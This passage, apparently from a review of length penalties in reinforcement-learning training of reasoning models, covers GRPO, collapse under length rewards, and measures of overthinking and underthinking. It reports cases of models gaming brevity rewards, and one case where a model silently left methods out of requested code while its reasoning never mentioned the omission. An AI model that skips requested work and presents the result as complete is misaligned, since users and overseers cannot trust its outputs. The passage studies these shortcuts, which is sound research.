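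One advantage of short answers is that a model can sample many of them quickly. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that DLER-7B could produce 256 answers per AIME problem in 85 seconds, and at least one was right on 83.3% of problems. The original model needed 16 answers and 221 seconds to reach that figure. This only helps if something, such as a test suite or a proof checker, can pick out the right answer.

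### Is the penalty to blame for lost accuracy, or the training?

GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably explains why a tiny discount was enough for Li and colleagues, but Arora and Zanette found that it can also ruin a length penalty. When every answer to a problem is right, the division cancels α. The four right answers in the table above would get advantages of about +1.19, +0.54, −0.22 and −1.50 whether α were 0.05 or 0.4. A penalty meant to be small then counts as much as correctness does on other problems. When Arora and Zanette added the division in their test, length and accuracy both fell sharply, so they left it out.

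Liu, Dong and colleagues go further and argue that lost accuracy comes mainly from poor optimization. They chose truncation because it is simple. Under ordinary GRPO, the 7B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling as its answers shortened. They traced the decline to three problems and changed the training to fix each one.

Early in training, many answers run past the limit and score zero, so a group of 16 may contain only one success. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives that success an advantage of 3.9, compared with 1 in an evenly split group. This magnifies what may be luck. When the standard deviation of the whole batch was used instead, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about 3 points higher than under GRPO at a similar length.

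The second problem is clipping. The tokens that hit the upper limit were often words such as "wait" and "alternatively," which begin a new line of reasoning. Clipping them made the model's outputs too uniform, so the researchers raised the limit.

The last is a shortage of useful problems. Early in training, all 16 answers scored zero on nearly half the problems, and later all 16 succeeded on about 40%. The researchers discarded both kinds of problem and sampled replacements. Without this step, answers settled at about 2,000 tokens even though the limit was 4,000. With it, answers quickly got shorter, then grew longer again as the model worked on harder problems.

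With all three changes, the 7B model's answers averaged 2,405 tokens across five maths tests, down from 7,747, and accuracy rose slightly on every test. The researchers also tried other penalties in the same recipe, including the maximum version of LCPO. These gave different trade-offs between length and accuracy along roughly the same curve, and none was better on both.

This is good evidence that the optimizer matters more than the exact formula, but it doesn't show that shortening preserves accuracy. When Liu, Dong and colleagues applied the recipe to a stronger model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They attribute the drop to public training data that is too easy for such a model, and they recovered the loss by scaling down a quarter of the weight changes and adding them to the original model. The merged model still used 46% fewer tokens. When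 Wu and colleagues retested the published DLER-7B, they measured 50.6% on AIME 2024 and 33.6% on AIME 2025, well below the 55.1% and 39.9% of the model it was trained from. Their own 7B model, also trained under a 4,000-token limit, scored 54.8% and 41.1%, so better training can apparently recover most of the loss at that size.

### Should the penalty depend on difficulty?

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, disagree that the formula hardly matters. They argue that mixing a fixed length penalty with correctness misjudges difficulty. Suppose a right answer earns 1 − γL and a wrong one earns zero. If a share p of the group is right, with mean length M, the advantage of a right answer before any division is

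(1 − p) − γ · (L − p · M).

The formula compares L with p · M, although M, the length of the other right answers, would be the better comparison. On a hard problem, p · M is much smaller than M. If p is 0.25, γ is 0.0001 and every right answer is 4,000 tokens long, the penalty lowers each right answer's advantage from 0.75 to 0.45, even though none is longer than the others.

The effect is real but easy to overstate, because only the gap between right and wrong answers shrinks. The scores of two right answers still differ by γ times the difference in their lengths, whatever p is. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also restores the gap between right and wrong if the right answers are all about equally long. The more serious danger is that γL has no upper bound. With the same γ, a right answer of 12,000 tokens scores −0.2, which is worse than a wrong one. Arora and Zanette's sigmoid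 prevents this by capping the penalty.

To fix both problems, Peng and colleagues compute the length penalty separately, using only the correct answers in a group, and multiply it by the share of the group's answers that are correct. The penalty therefore applies in full to a problem the model always solves and is close to zero for one it solves once in 16 attempts. They trained the 1.5B R1-Distill model on about 2,500 competition problems. Each cell gives accuracy and mean tokens.

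| Training | GSM8K | AIME 2025 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2%, 1,683 | 21.9%, 12,158 | 65.0%, 6,612 |
| No penalty | 85.1%, 1,921 | 25.0%, 11,202 | 68.1%, 6,061 |
| Fixed penalty per token | 76.1%, 421 | 23.3%, 10,160 | 64.6%, 4,747 |
| ThinkPrune, 4,000-token limit | 83.2%, 1,138 | 25.2%, 8,879 | 66.7%, 4,590 |
| Penalty scaled by success rate | 85.0%, 1,211 | 26.5%, 9,616 | 68.5%, 4,908 |

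The scaled penalty did best overall. Compared with training without a penalty, the fixed penalty lowered accuracy by 9 points on the easiest test and by less than 2 on the hardest. This doesn't quite fit the critique by Peng and colleagues, who expected a fixed penalty to be too harsh on hard problems and too lenient on easy ones. Arora and Zanette's account fits better, because the run with the fixed penalty used GRPO, which magnifies the penalty most when all the answers are right. On DeepScaleR, a stronger 1.5B model, even the scaled penalty lowered accuracy on AIME 2025, from 31.1% to 29.8%.

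Other methods also use the success rate to judge difficulty. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) multiplies its penalty by 1 − e^(−αδ), which grows with δ, the number of right answers in the group. With α at 0.1, the factor is 0.10 for one right answer and 0.80 for 16. Liu, Dong and colleagues tried halving the limit to 2,000 tokens for problems that the model solved more than half the time. This saved another 10% of tokens for the 7B model, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 55.6% to 53.9%.

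Wu and colleagues give a reason to concentrate on easy problems. They tracked problems that a model already solved every time at the start of training. These had zero advantage and there was no KL penalty, so training on them could not have changed answer length directly. The model's answers to them still grew longer and used more words like "however" and "wait," as its answers to hard problems did. This supports the suggestion that Ring-Zero's length inertia came from habits learned on hard problems. Cutting unusually long answers on every problem, instead of only the fully solved ones, lowered AIME 2024 accuracy from 52.2% to 47.8% and barely shortened answers further.

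### The hardest problems, and subjects other than maths

Average accuracy can rise even when accuracy on hard problems falls. In Yu, Gao and colleagues' comparison, Arora and Zanette's penalty raised the 1.5B model's accuracy on GSM8K from 78.5% to 84.3% but lowered it on AIME 2024 from 30.0% to 25.8%. ARLCP avoided this loss on the Qwen-based models, but it lowered a Llama-based 8B model's AIME 2024 score from 48.5% to 44.6%, although the model's average over the five tests rose by 2 points.

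The clearest loss is in the largest model that Wu and colleagues trained, with 32 billion parameters.

| 32B model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4%, 10,299 tokens | 56.0%, 12,385 | 94.3%, 3,557 |
| 8,000-token limit | 73.2%, 4,151 | 59.6%, 5,301 | 95.0%, 1,369 |
| 4,000-token limit | 65.3%, 2,622 | 52.5%, 2,782 | 94.5%, 861 |

Under the tighter limit, the model kept its accuracy on MATH500 with a quarter of the tokens but lost 7 points on AIME 2024. Smaller models kept or improved their AIME 2024 accuracy under the same limit, perhaps because they had more to learn from the training and couldn't have solved many of the problems that need long reasoning anyway. A limit that doesn't lower a small model's accuracy may therefore be too tight for a stronger one.

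Models trained to be brief on maths are often briefer elsewhere. After outlier truncation, the 7B model used 38% fewer tokens on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and its accuracy rose from 31.8% to 34.8%. The 7B ARLCP model used 41% fewer tokens on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and its accuracy rose from 63.4% to 64.1%. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), which also used only maths for training, reports shorter answers with minimal loss in science, commonsense, code and long-document tasks.

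There is much less evidence on tasks without a short, checkable answer. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), a penalty of up to half a point improved both accuracy and efficiency when a 7B model judged whether a story contained a plot hole. But this is still a yes-or-no question, and the researchers expect such a penalty to be hard to balance in long-form writing, where length is part of the product.

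### Length control in released models

Some developers describe the length rewards they used in their own models. Kimi Team trained first without the penalty, because it could slow early learning, and then applied it at constant strength. To make a separate short-answer model, it ran a second phase with the penalty and a much lower limit on output length. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar comparison within each group, applied only to right answers. The strength of the penalty adapts so that it does not fade too early.

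In 2026, Tang and colleagues controlled Ring-Zero's length without such a term, through fine-tuning and the choice of loss.

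## When does a length penalty make a model skip part of the work?

A length penalty gives a model more reward for shorter outputs, so it can teach the model to skip necessary work as well as redundant text. The risk seems greatest when the penalty also applies to wrong answers and when training continues after most of the redundant text is gone. Several such runs ended with models that gave little more than an answer and solved far fewer problems. Milder penalties have led to smaller shortcuts that did not show up in maths scores.

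### Four wrong answers

Suppose GRPO samples four answers to a hard problem and all of them are wrong. The shortest, at 200 tokens, is a guess. The longest, at 1,000 tokens, uses the right method but makes an arithmetic error in the last line. If the reward depends only on correctness, all four score zero and the model learns nothing from them. If the reward also subtracts a small amount for each token, the scores differ only because of length, and training favors the guess. The table gives the advantages under three kinds of penalty.

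| Wrong answer | Penalty on every answer | Penalty on long wrong answers, no bonus for short ones | Penalty on right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | +1.18 | +0.58 | 0 |
| 400 tokens | +0.51 | +0.58 | 0 |
| 600 tokens | −0.17 | +0.58 | 0 |
| 1,000 tokens | −1.52 | −1.73 | 0 |

The middle column follows the rule in Kimi k1.5, and *ERR+* (2026), a method for shortening reasoning, uses a similar rule. In that column, a guess scores no higher than a 600-token attempt, but the near miss still scores lowest.

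The size of the penalty doesn't affect these numbers, because every answer in the group is wrong and GRPO divides the size out. It matters a great deal when some answers are right. With a penalty of 0.3 points per 8,192 tokens, the advantages of the guess and the near miss differ by 2.7 here but would differ by only about 0.06 in a group where half the answers were right. Most of the pressure to fail sooner should therefore come from problems the model can't yet solve, which were common early in the DLER training.

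A length penalty applied only to right answers gives no signal when every answer in a group is wrong, but it can still reward a model for skipping work. In the earlier example of Arora and Zanette's reward, a right answer earned 0.95 at 200 tokens and 0.84 at 1,000. A 1,000-token method that succeeds 80% of the time therefore earns 0.67 on average, while a 200-token method that succeeds 72% of the time earns 0.68. The model would get slightly more reward by switching to the shorter method, even though its accuracy would fall by 8 percentage points.

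### Tests of penalties on wrong answers

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, come closest to isolating the effect of penalizing the length of wrong answers. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps on about 15,000 maths problems, changing only the reward between runs. One version subtracted 0.3 · length/8,192 from every answer's score. Another gave right answers a bonus that shrank with length at the same rate, and ignored the length of wrong ones. Each cell gives accuracy on MATH500 and mean tokens. Before training, the model scored 88.8% and averaged 5,553 tokens.

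| Reward | Step 400 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on every answer | 86.8%, 3,279 | 68.0%, 561 |
| Right answers only, first run | 88.6%, 4,678 | 84.4%, 2,255 |
| Right answers only, second run | 87.8%, 2,778 | 59.6%, 591 |

Applying the length penalty to every answer cut output length by 90% and accuracy by 21 points. On AIME 2025, the share of problems the model solved fell from 30% to zero. Up to step 400, the run had looked successful, with 41% fewer tokens and a 2-point loss in accuracy.

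Exempting wrong answers from the length penalty wasn't enough to prevent a collapse. The two runs that exempted them differed only in their random seed, and one lost more accuracy than the run that penalized all answers.

Across all their experiments, Lee and colleagues count a collapse in all eight runs where a wrong answer's score varied continuously with its length, and in one of the other six. Three of the runs are hard to interpret because the printed formula takes fewer points from longer wrong answers, while the analysis assumes that it takes more.

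Contrary to their explanation, advantages in an all-wrong group don't grow without limit as the answers approach the same length, because dividing by the standard deviation keeps every advantage in a group of 16 below 4. The problem is that the advantages don't shrink either. In a group of two, wrong answers of 500 and 501 tokens get +1 and −1, just as answers of 500 and 5,000 tokens would.

Lee and colleagues propose a remedy that excludes wrong answers and weakens the brevity bonus whenever accuracy drops by more than 2 points. The model trained this way finished at 88.4% accuracy with 2,134 tokens, but its accuracy on the hardest level of MATH500 still fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

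Rewarding short wrong answers can make a model write more. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B partly on reasoning that they had cut short and forced to a conclusion, and gave a bonus to the shorter right answers to each problem. When they extended the bonus to shorter wrong answers, the model was less accurate and wrote much more, on average, across five maths tests.

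| Weight on brevity and on correctness | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.9% | 4,765 |
| 0 and 0.9 | 62.4% | 3,974 |
| 0.9 and 1.0 | 61.8% | 3,243 |
| 1.0 and 0.9 | 63.3% | 2,710 |
| 1.0 and 1.5 | 62.4% | 4,547 |
| 1.5 and 1.0 | 60.3% | 4,482 |
| Bonus for wrong answers too | 60.2% | 4,658 |

Han and colleagues explain that when every answer can earn a bonus for brevity, a short wrong answer and a long right one earn similar rewards, which weakens the pressure to shorten right answers. With their settings, the shortest wrong answer could outscore the longest right one, by about 1.19 to 0.95. That could explain the lower accuracy, but it doesn't explain the extra length, because the bonus should still favor short outputs.

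The other rows suggest that these runs are erratic. Changing the weights from 1.0 and 0.9 to 1.5 and 1.0 made outputs two-thirds longer, and two of the runs with a brevity bonus produced longer outputs than the run without one. The run that rewarded short wrong answers may have gone badly by chance.

*To Think or Not to Think* describes one way a length penalty can make a model skip part of the work. Its simplest reward subtracted length from the score of every answer, right or wrong. Qwen3-4B's outputs got shorter at first with no loss of correctness, then longer again, mainly because the wrong answers grew. The paper conjectures that continued pressure to be brief damaged the model's ability to complete a solution, which led to invalid or incoherent text. Long wrong answers score worst under this reward, so their growth looks like a breakdown in training rather than something the reward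 encouraged.

The paper instead proposes CARE, which compares the shorter and longer halves of each group of answers. It penalizes length only if the shorter half is more accurate, and rewards length if the longer half is. When every answer is wrong, the halves tie and length doesn't count. On four maths tests, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 57.4% with 6,907 tokens when trained with CARE, compared with 54.8% with 7,767 tokens when rewarded for correctness alone.

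Outputs can also grow under a length penalty that only scales the reward for correctness. Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model with and without such a penalty. With the penalty, outputs averaged 5,009 tokens instead of 3,513, and the reasoning broke into 142 mostly very short segments instead of 27. Song and colleagues think that the penalty disrupted learning and that the model kept up its accuracy by rushing through many small steps.

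### Length collapse and training collapse

*Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a length reward can fail. In a *length collapse*, outputs shrink drastically while the training reward keeps rising, whereas in a *training collapse* the reward falls along with the length. Qwen2.5-7B had a length collapse under a cosine reward, in which the score follows a cosine curve as length grows. It had a training collapse under a penalty that gets stronger as the model's success rate on a problem rises, so adjusting the penalty for difficulty doesn't guarantee stable training.

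A developer who watches only the reward would notice a training collapse but miss a length collapse. The reward can rise during a length collapse because it includes the length term or, as Wang and colleagues suspect, because the model has memorized answers to the training questions.

The table compares models trained with GRPO using different rewards. Each cell gives accuracy and mean tokens. GPQA is a science test with four options per question.

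| Model and reward | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness only | 78.2%, 535 | 29.8%, 628 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, cosine reward | 63.4%, 291 | 33.8%, 308 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Kimi k1.5 reward | 66.4%, 302 | 32.3%, 88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, correctness only | 28.8%, 599 | 31.3%, 549 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cosine reward | 10.0%, 11 | 25.8%, 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Kimi k1.5 reward | 21.4%, 97 | 28.3%, 39 |

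On MATH500, the cosine reward removed text that Qwen2.5-7B needed, and its accuracy fell by 15 points. Llama-3.1-8B's responses became only long enough to state an answer, and its accuracy fell by about two-thirds. On GPQA, Llama's accuracy fell to about 25%, the level of random guessing, while Qwen's didn't fall. Wang and colleagues don't report how the cosine reward scored wrong answers, so these results can't show whether the losses came from rewarding short wrong answers more than long ones.

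You can't tell from a single short output whether the model skipped anything. When Wang and colleagues asked for the solutions to x²/(x − 3)² ≥ 0, the Qwen model trained with the cosine reward wrote only the answer, every real number except 3, which is right. They call this rote memorization, but the problem is easy enough to solve at a glance. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) points out the same ambiguity in a model that predicts search queries. A short trace may mean the user's intent was obvious, or that the model guessed a popular query without using the input.

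Wang and colleagues' remedy uses a second model to score how concise the reasoning is, and counts that score only if the answer is right. With this reward, Qwen2.5-7B reached 76.0% on MATH500 with 398 tokens. When they added the conciseness score whether or not the answer was right, performance on their validation problems dropped by 9.8%. This comparison supports exempting wrong answers from a length penalty more directly than the table does, because both versions measured conciseness the same way.

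Outputs can also collapse without a length penalty, as they did when the audio model rewarded for correctness and format stopped reasoning. Yu and colleagues found that the length penalty in their fuller reward stabilized training. When they removed it but kept the points for good reasoning, outputs grew until training became unstable.

### A collapse when wrong answers earned nothing

In *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, Dai, Liu and Si (2025) saw accuracy collapse under a length penalty that applied only to correct answers. They trained Qwen3-8B with Arora and Zanette's reward on maths problems it solved in two to six of eight attempts. Accuracy began to fall after about 40 training steps.

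| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95.4%, 2,370 tokens | 93.4%, 5,577 | 74.1%, 15,326 |
| Length penalty, before the collapse | 95.4%, 1,323 | 94.2%, 2,874 | 71.9%, 9,266 |
| Length penalty, after the collapse | 94.6%, 250 | 86.0%, 507 | 32.1%, 2,037 |
| GRPO-λ | 95.5%, 1,114 | 96.0%, 2,990 | 74.4%, 8,714 |

The collapsed model used about a tenth of the original tokens on every test. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, accuracy fell by less than a point, so almost all of the text it cut was unnecessary. On AIME, the same shortening made it fail more than half of the problems it used to solve. Average accuracy across five tests fell from 81.9% to 68.5%.

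GRPO's division by the standard deviation likely contributes, and Dai and colleagues kept it although Arora and Zanette had found it harmful. The reward also depends only on relative length, so a model that averages 300 tokens is under as much pressure to shorten its answers as one that averages 10,000.

Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, also gave wrong answers a reward of zero, but they didn't divide by the standard deviation, and their bonus for brevity barely changes with length when answers are long. Their 7-billion-parameter model used 29% fewer tokens on AIME 2024 with no loss of accuracy. On GSM8K it used 87% fewer and lost 2.5 points of accuracy. But they trained only on GSM8K problems, so this isn't a clean comparison.

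GRPO-λ, the remedy from Dai and colleagues, ranks the problems in each batch by the share of correct answers and applies the length penalty only to the top 20%. The rest get a reward for correctness alone. Training stayed stable for the 100 steps shown, and the model used about half as many tokens as the original with slightly higher average accuracy. If shortening starts to lower accuracy on one problem, that problem can fall out of the top 20% and stop getting the penalty. But because the method uses a ranking rather than a fixed threshold, a fifth of the problems always get the penalty, even if accuracy is falling on every problem.

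### Shortcuts outside maths

A model can keep its maths accuracy and still take shortcuts elsewhere. In early 2026, two researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 2,400 maths problems, using Arora and Zanette's reward, this time without the division. Nothing collapsed, and accuracy on AIME 2025 held up, although they sampled only one answer per problem at each checkpoint. They then looked for side effects.

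In one test, the model had to count the spelling errors in a 2,500-token text that contained only one, "independant." The original model went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After 100 training steps with α at 0.4, the model was right 84% of the time. In half of the failures, it had checked the text paragraph by paragraph and reported no errors. With 100 attempts per model, the drop is about 2.3 standard errors, so its size is uncertain. The test also didn't include a model that had the same training without a penalty.

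The model reached the end of the text, but it replaced a reliable check with one too coarse for the task. It did this at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty had affected the plan as well as the wording.

In the other test, a more heavily compressed model, trained for 60 further steps at α = 0.6, had to turn one method of a Python class into a standalone function and return the complete code. Its score fell sharply on two of the tasks. It wrote the new function correctly and copied the class up to where the old method had been, but often stopped there, leaving out the methods that followed.

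None of the missing methods needed any changes. When the researchers reordered the class so that a later method did need editing, performance recovered completely. The model had made every edit and skipped only the copying. The researchers consider this a mild form of laziness that respects the essence of the task, and a programmer who wanted only the changes might prefer it. But the request was for the full code, so the output was incomplete, and anyone who replaced the old class with it would lose working methods. A second model that read the reasoning couldn't detect the omission, because the reasoning never mentioned leaving anything out.

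The other results were mostly reassuring. On 100 ordinary chat requests, a model judge found no meaningful difference in false claims, confusion, tone or amount of information between answers from models trained with and without the penalty. On 2,500 prompts about fraud and deception, curt refusals became more common and explained refusals less common, but the overall refusal rate barely changed. The researchers had also worried that shorter reasoning would hide more, but when they planted hints in multiple-choice questions, the penalized models acknowledged relying on the hints in their reasoning more often than before.

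Two hand-picked cases can show that such shortcuts happen, but not how often they happen. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may behave differently.

### Could the models have done the work?

A model that stops early may produce the same short output as one that can no longer do the work. Telling them apart requires trying to get the trained model to do the missing part.

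The researchers showed that the model could still do the work it skipped in both shortcuts. When they prompted it to work through the spelling task step by step, it went back to checking every word. In the refactoring task, it wrote out the later methods once one of them needed an edit. The refactoring result is the clearest example of a model ending a task that it could have finished, and it fits the definition of abandonment if the task is to return the whole class. However, it is weak evidence that a model will give up on something difficult, because only copying remained.

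The collapses did far more damage, but it is less clear that the models were skipping work they could still do. Before its collapse, Qwen3-8B could solve many of the AIME problems it later failed, so its answers ended before work that would once have helped. Wang and colleagues infer from the outputs that their collapsed model's capacity for logical reasoning was impaired, which would make its short answers a symptom of lost ability. A more direct test would be to give the collapsed model the first few hundred tokens of a sound solution and let it continue. If accuracy recovered, the model would mainly have learned to stop too soon.

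## Are overthinking and underthinking opposite effects of reward?

Overthinking means spending many more reasoning tokens on a problem than it needs, and underthinking means leaving promising lines of reasoning too early. They are not simply opposites, because the answers in which researchers found underthinking were also often very long, as the model kept dropping one idea and starting another. Rewarding shorter answers can reduce overthinking, but researchers don't yet know whether reward causes either fault.

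### Measuring overthinking

In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced two widely cited measures of overthinking. They studied two early reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. When they asked QwQ for the sum of 2 and 3, it gave the answer within 39 tokens, then solved the problem 12 more times, using methods including subtraction, binary and Roman numerals. The whole output was 901 tokens long.

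They split each output into solutions, meaning parts that state an answer, and defined *outcome efficiency* as

(1/N) · Σᵢ σᵢ · T̂ᵢ/Tᵢ,

where N is the number of questions, Tᵢ is the length of output i and T̂ᵢ is the number of tokens up to its first right answer. σᵢ is 1 if any solution in the output is right and 0 otherwise. The output for 2 + 3 scores 39/901, or 4.3%. *Process efficiency* is the share of tokens in solutions that use a new strategy. GPT-4o sorted the 13 solutions into seven strategies, which gives 35.8%.

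The table shows accuracy, mean tokens and outcome efficiency on ASDIV, a set of primary-school word problems, and on MATH500. The last row shows QwQ after Chen and colleagues trained it to prefer shorter outputs.

| Model | ASDIV | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, no long reasoning | 95.6%, 166, 95.6% | 75.4%, 553, 75.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1%, 845, 45.9% | 96.4%, 2,704, 51.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 96.9%, 742, 41.9% | 93.0%, 2,408, 52.3% |
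| QwQ, trained to be shorter | 96.8%, 382, 77.6% | 92.8%, 1,331, 80.0% |

The first solution was correct in more than 92% of outputs that contained a correct answer. QwQ also produced more solutions for easy problems than for hard ones, averaging 3.7 on the two easiest levels of MATH500 and 3.0 on the two hardest.

Outcome efficiency is a poor measure of which model is better. Llama writes a single solution, so its efficiency equals its accuracy, and on MATH500 it has a higher efficiency than QwQ even though its accuracy is 18 points lower. The measure also counts every check of a right answer as waste, and it gives full credit for a right answer that the model later replaces with a wrong one.

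*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in five later open models, which produced 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after reaching their final answer. Much of that text is hard to remove without losing accuracy. Stopping Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking as soon as consecutive trial answers agreed cut its average accuracy from 81.7% to 23.2%. The paper's own method waits until the reasoning starts to repeat itself and then checks that the answer is stable. It kept accuracy at 82.5% but saved only 28% of the tokens.

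Some models overthink far less than others. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models, partly on simple questions such as how long a one-meter rod is in centimeters. Most of the models that reason before answering used more than 1,300 thinking tokens on these questions. OpenAI's o3 used 235 and its open model GPT-OSS-120B used 154, with about the same accuracy. Part of the excess seems to come from the question's format, since each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question led models to use about 42 more thinking tokens.

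The gap has since become very wide. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten recent models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. GPT-6 Astra did best and used 319 thinking tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 used 24,015 and succeeded 32% of the time. The stronger models concentrated their thinking on the hardest tasks, while the weaker ones thought almost as long about easy tasks as about hard ones.

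### Measuring underthinking

In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked at the same early models' wrong answers to the hardest level of MATH500, the science questions of GPQA Diamond and the competition problems of AIME. To divide each answer into thoughts, they collected expressions that can mark a change of approach, such as "alternatively." Llama-3.3-70B then searched each answer for these expressions and judged which ones marked a real change.

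On AIME 2024, wrong answers were more than three times as long as right ones, and the model switched thoughts about five times as often in them, partly because the problems were harder. Frequent switching could also mean that the model had no good ideas. Wang and colleagues therefore gave two other models each thought, along with the problem and the known answer, and had them rate their confidence that the thought could lead to a solution. They counted a thought as correct if either model gave it the highest rating.

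The underthinking score averages over the N wrong answers:

(1/N) · Σᵢ (1 − T̂ᵢ/Tᵢ).

Here T̂ᵢ is the number of tokens up to the end of the first correct thought. If an answer has no correct thought, T̂ᵢ equals Tᵢ and the answer scores zero. In one example, QwQ had a workable approach to a geometry problem by token 411. It dropped that approach, went through 24 more thoughts and ended with a guess at token 7,681, so the answer scores 0.95.

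By this method, more than 70% of wrong answers contained at least one correct thought. The true figure is probably lower, because when Wang and colleagues checked their judges on 90 final thoughts, the judges accepted 18% of the incorrect ones. If such errors were independent, an answer with six thoughts, all incorrect, would have a 70% chance of containing at least one that the judges accepted, and an answer with ten would have an 87% chance. Errors on the same problem are unlikely to be fully independent, so the inflation may be smaller.

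The score also mixes abandonment with length, so a model that gives up on the problem soon after abandoning an idea scores low. If QwQ had guessed at token 500, it would have abandoned the same idea just as early, but its score would have been only 0.18.

Stronger models did not consistently score better. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.37 and QwQ scored 0.65, but on the hard MATH500 problems R1 scored 0.65 and QwQ scored 0.58.

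### Making models stay with an idea

To test whether switching thoughts does harm, Wang and colleagues discouraged it during generation, without retraining the model. For the first 600 tokens of each thought, they subtracted 3 from the model's raw score for words such as "alternatively." This divides the odds of choosing one of those words by about 20.

| Model and test | Switching words per answer | Accuracy |
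|---|---|---|
| QwQ, MATH500 level 5 | 12.6 → 5.7 | 83.1% → 83.7% |
| QwQ, GPQA Diamond | 21.1 → 7.3 | 57.6% → 59.1% |
| QwQ, AIME 2024 | 16.1 → 13.9 | 38.3% → 44.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 8.2 → 4.5 | 61.4% → 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 13.8 → 5.7 | 73.8% → 74.8% |

Accuracy rose every time, so some of the switching probably did lead to wrong answers. But if premature switching caused most of the errors, we would expect the biggest cuts in switching to bring the biggest gains, and they didn't. QwQ used two-thirds fewer switching words on GPQA and gained 1.5 points, while on AIME it used 14% fewer and gained 5.8. Many of the ideas the models dropped were presumably worth dropping. A model can also change its approach without using one of the listed words. Asking R1 to finish every idea lowered its accuracy to 72.4%.

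Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SmartSwitch*, used a simpler measure, the number of thoughts shorter than a set length, such as 100 tokens. On MATH500, this number rose steadily with problem difficulty and was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Both results are weaker evidence of underthinking than they seem, because a long answer has room for more short thoughts and a bad idea may need only a few dozen tokens to rule out.

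Their remedy is more selective than a penalty on every switch. When a model changes direction, a separate reward model scores the thought it just left. If the score is high, the system goes back to the end of that thought, adds a sentence encouraging the model to go deeper, and lets it continue. On AIME 2024, QwQ-32B's accuracy rose from 79.5% to 86.7%, and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's rose from 28.9% to 40.0%. Four of the five models tested also wrote 3% to 14% less, and the fifth wrote 2% more.

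The size of the gains is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues describe their scores as averages over 32 answers per problem, but all ten of the AIME scores with SmartSwitch correspond to a whole number of problems out of 30, as scores from single runs would. The reward model also supplies information about which ideas are good, so the gains can't all be attributed to persistence.

### Too long and too short at once

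The geometry answer was thousands of tokens too long, but it said too little about the idea that could have worked. Cutting it off at token 1,000 would have saved money without producing a right answer, and letting it run to 15,000 would probably have produced more detours. A single scale from too short to too long can't describe an answer that needs more text in one place and less everywhere else. Because an answer can have both problems at once, SmartSwitch could make models more persistent and still shorten most of their outputs.

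The long puzzle traces in which DeepSeek V3.2 explicitly gave up may fit the same description. In *TopoBench*, they were more than a fifth longer than the model's other failures. It is less clear whether they contained a promising idea, since no one scored their individual thoughts.

A model can also err by staying with an idea too long. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) traced the solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried while it reasoned about puzzles. On easy puzzles, it often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. On somewhat harder puzzles, it found the right solution late, after several wrong ones. On the hardest puzzles, it often fixed on an early wrong solution and wasted the rest of its tokens. A penalty on switching ideas would make this last failure worse.

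### Less reasoning on the hardest puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested five reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could adjust, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which a stack of N disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves to transfer. As the puzzles grew, the models at first used more thinking tokens. Near the size at which accuracy fell to zero, they began to use fewer, even though most were far below their output limits. The drop was steepest for OpenAI's o3-mini and mildest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If more thinking would have helped, the models abandoned these puzzles too early.

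Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the models were avoiding needless output. In a replication, one model had cut its list of moves short "to avoid making this too long." In a small number of trials, Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, and nearly all attempts succeeded in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen also pointed out that another puzzle, River Crossing, has no solution for six or more pairs of people when the boat holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted those cases as failures.

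In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing cases with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They replied that output limits can't explain the remaining failures. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, a solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens out of a budget of 64,000, and the models usually made their first illegal move within the first 50 of the 255 moves. Giving the models the algorithm didn't help either. This is a good answer to the claim that the models ran out of room, but it doesn't rule out that they also thought less because they were unwilling to write out a long solution.

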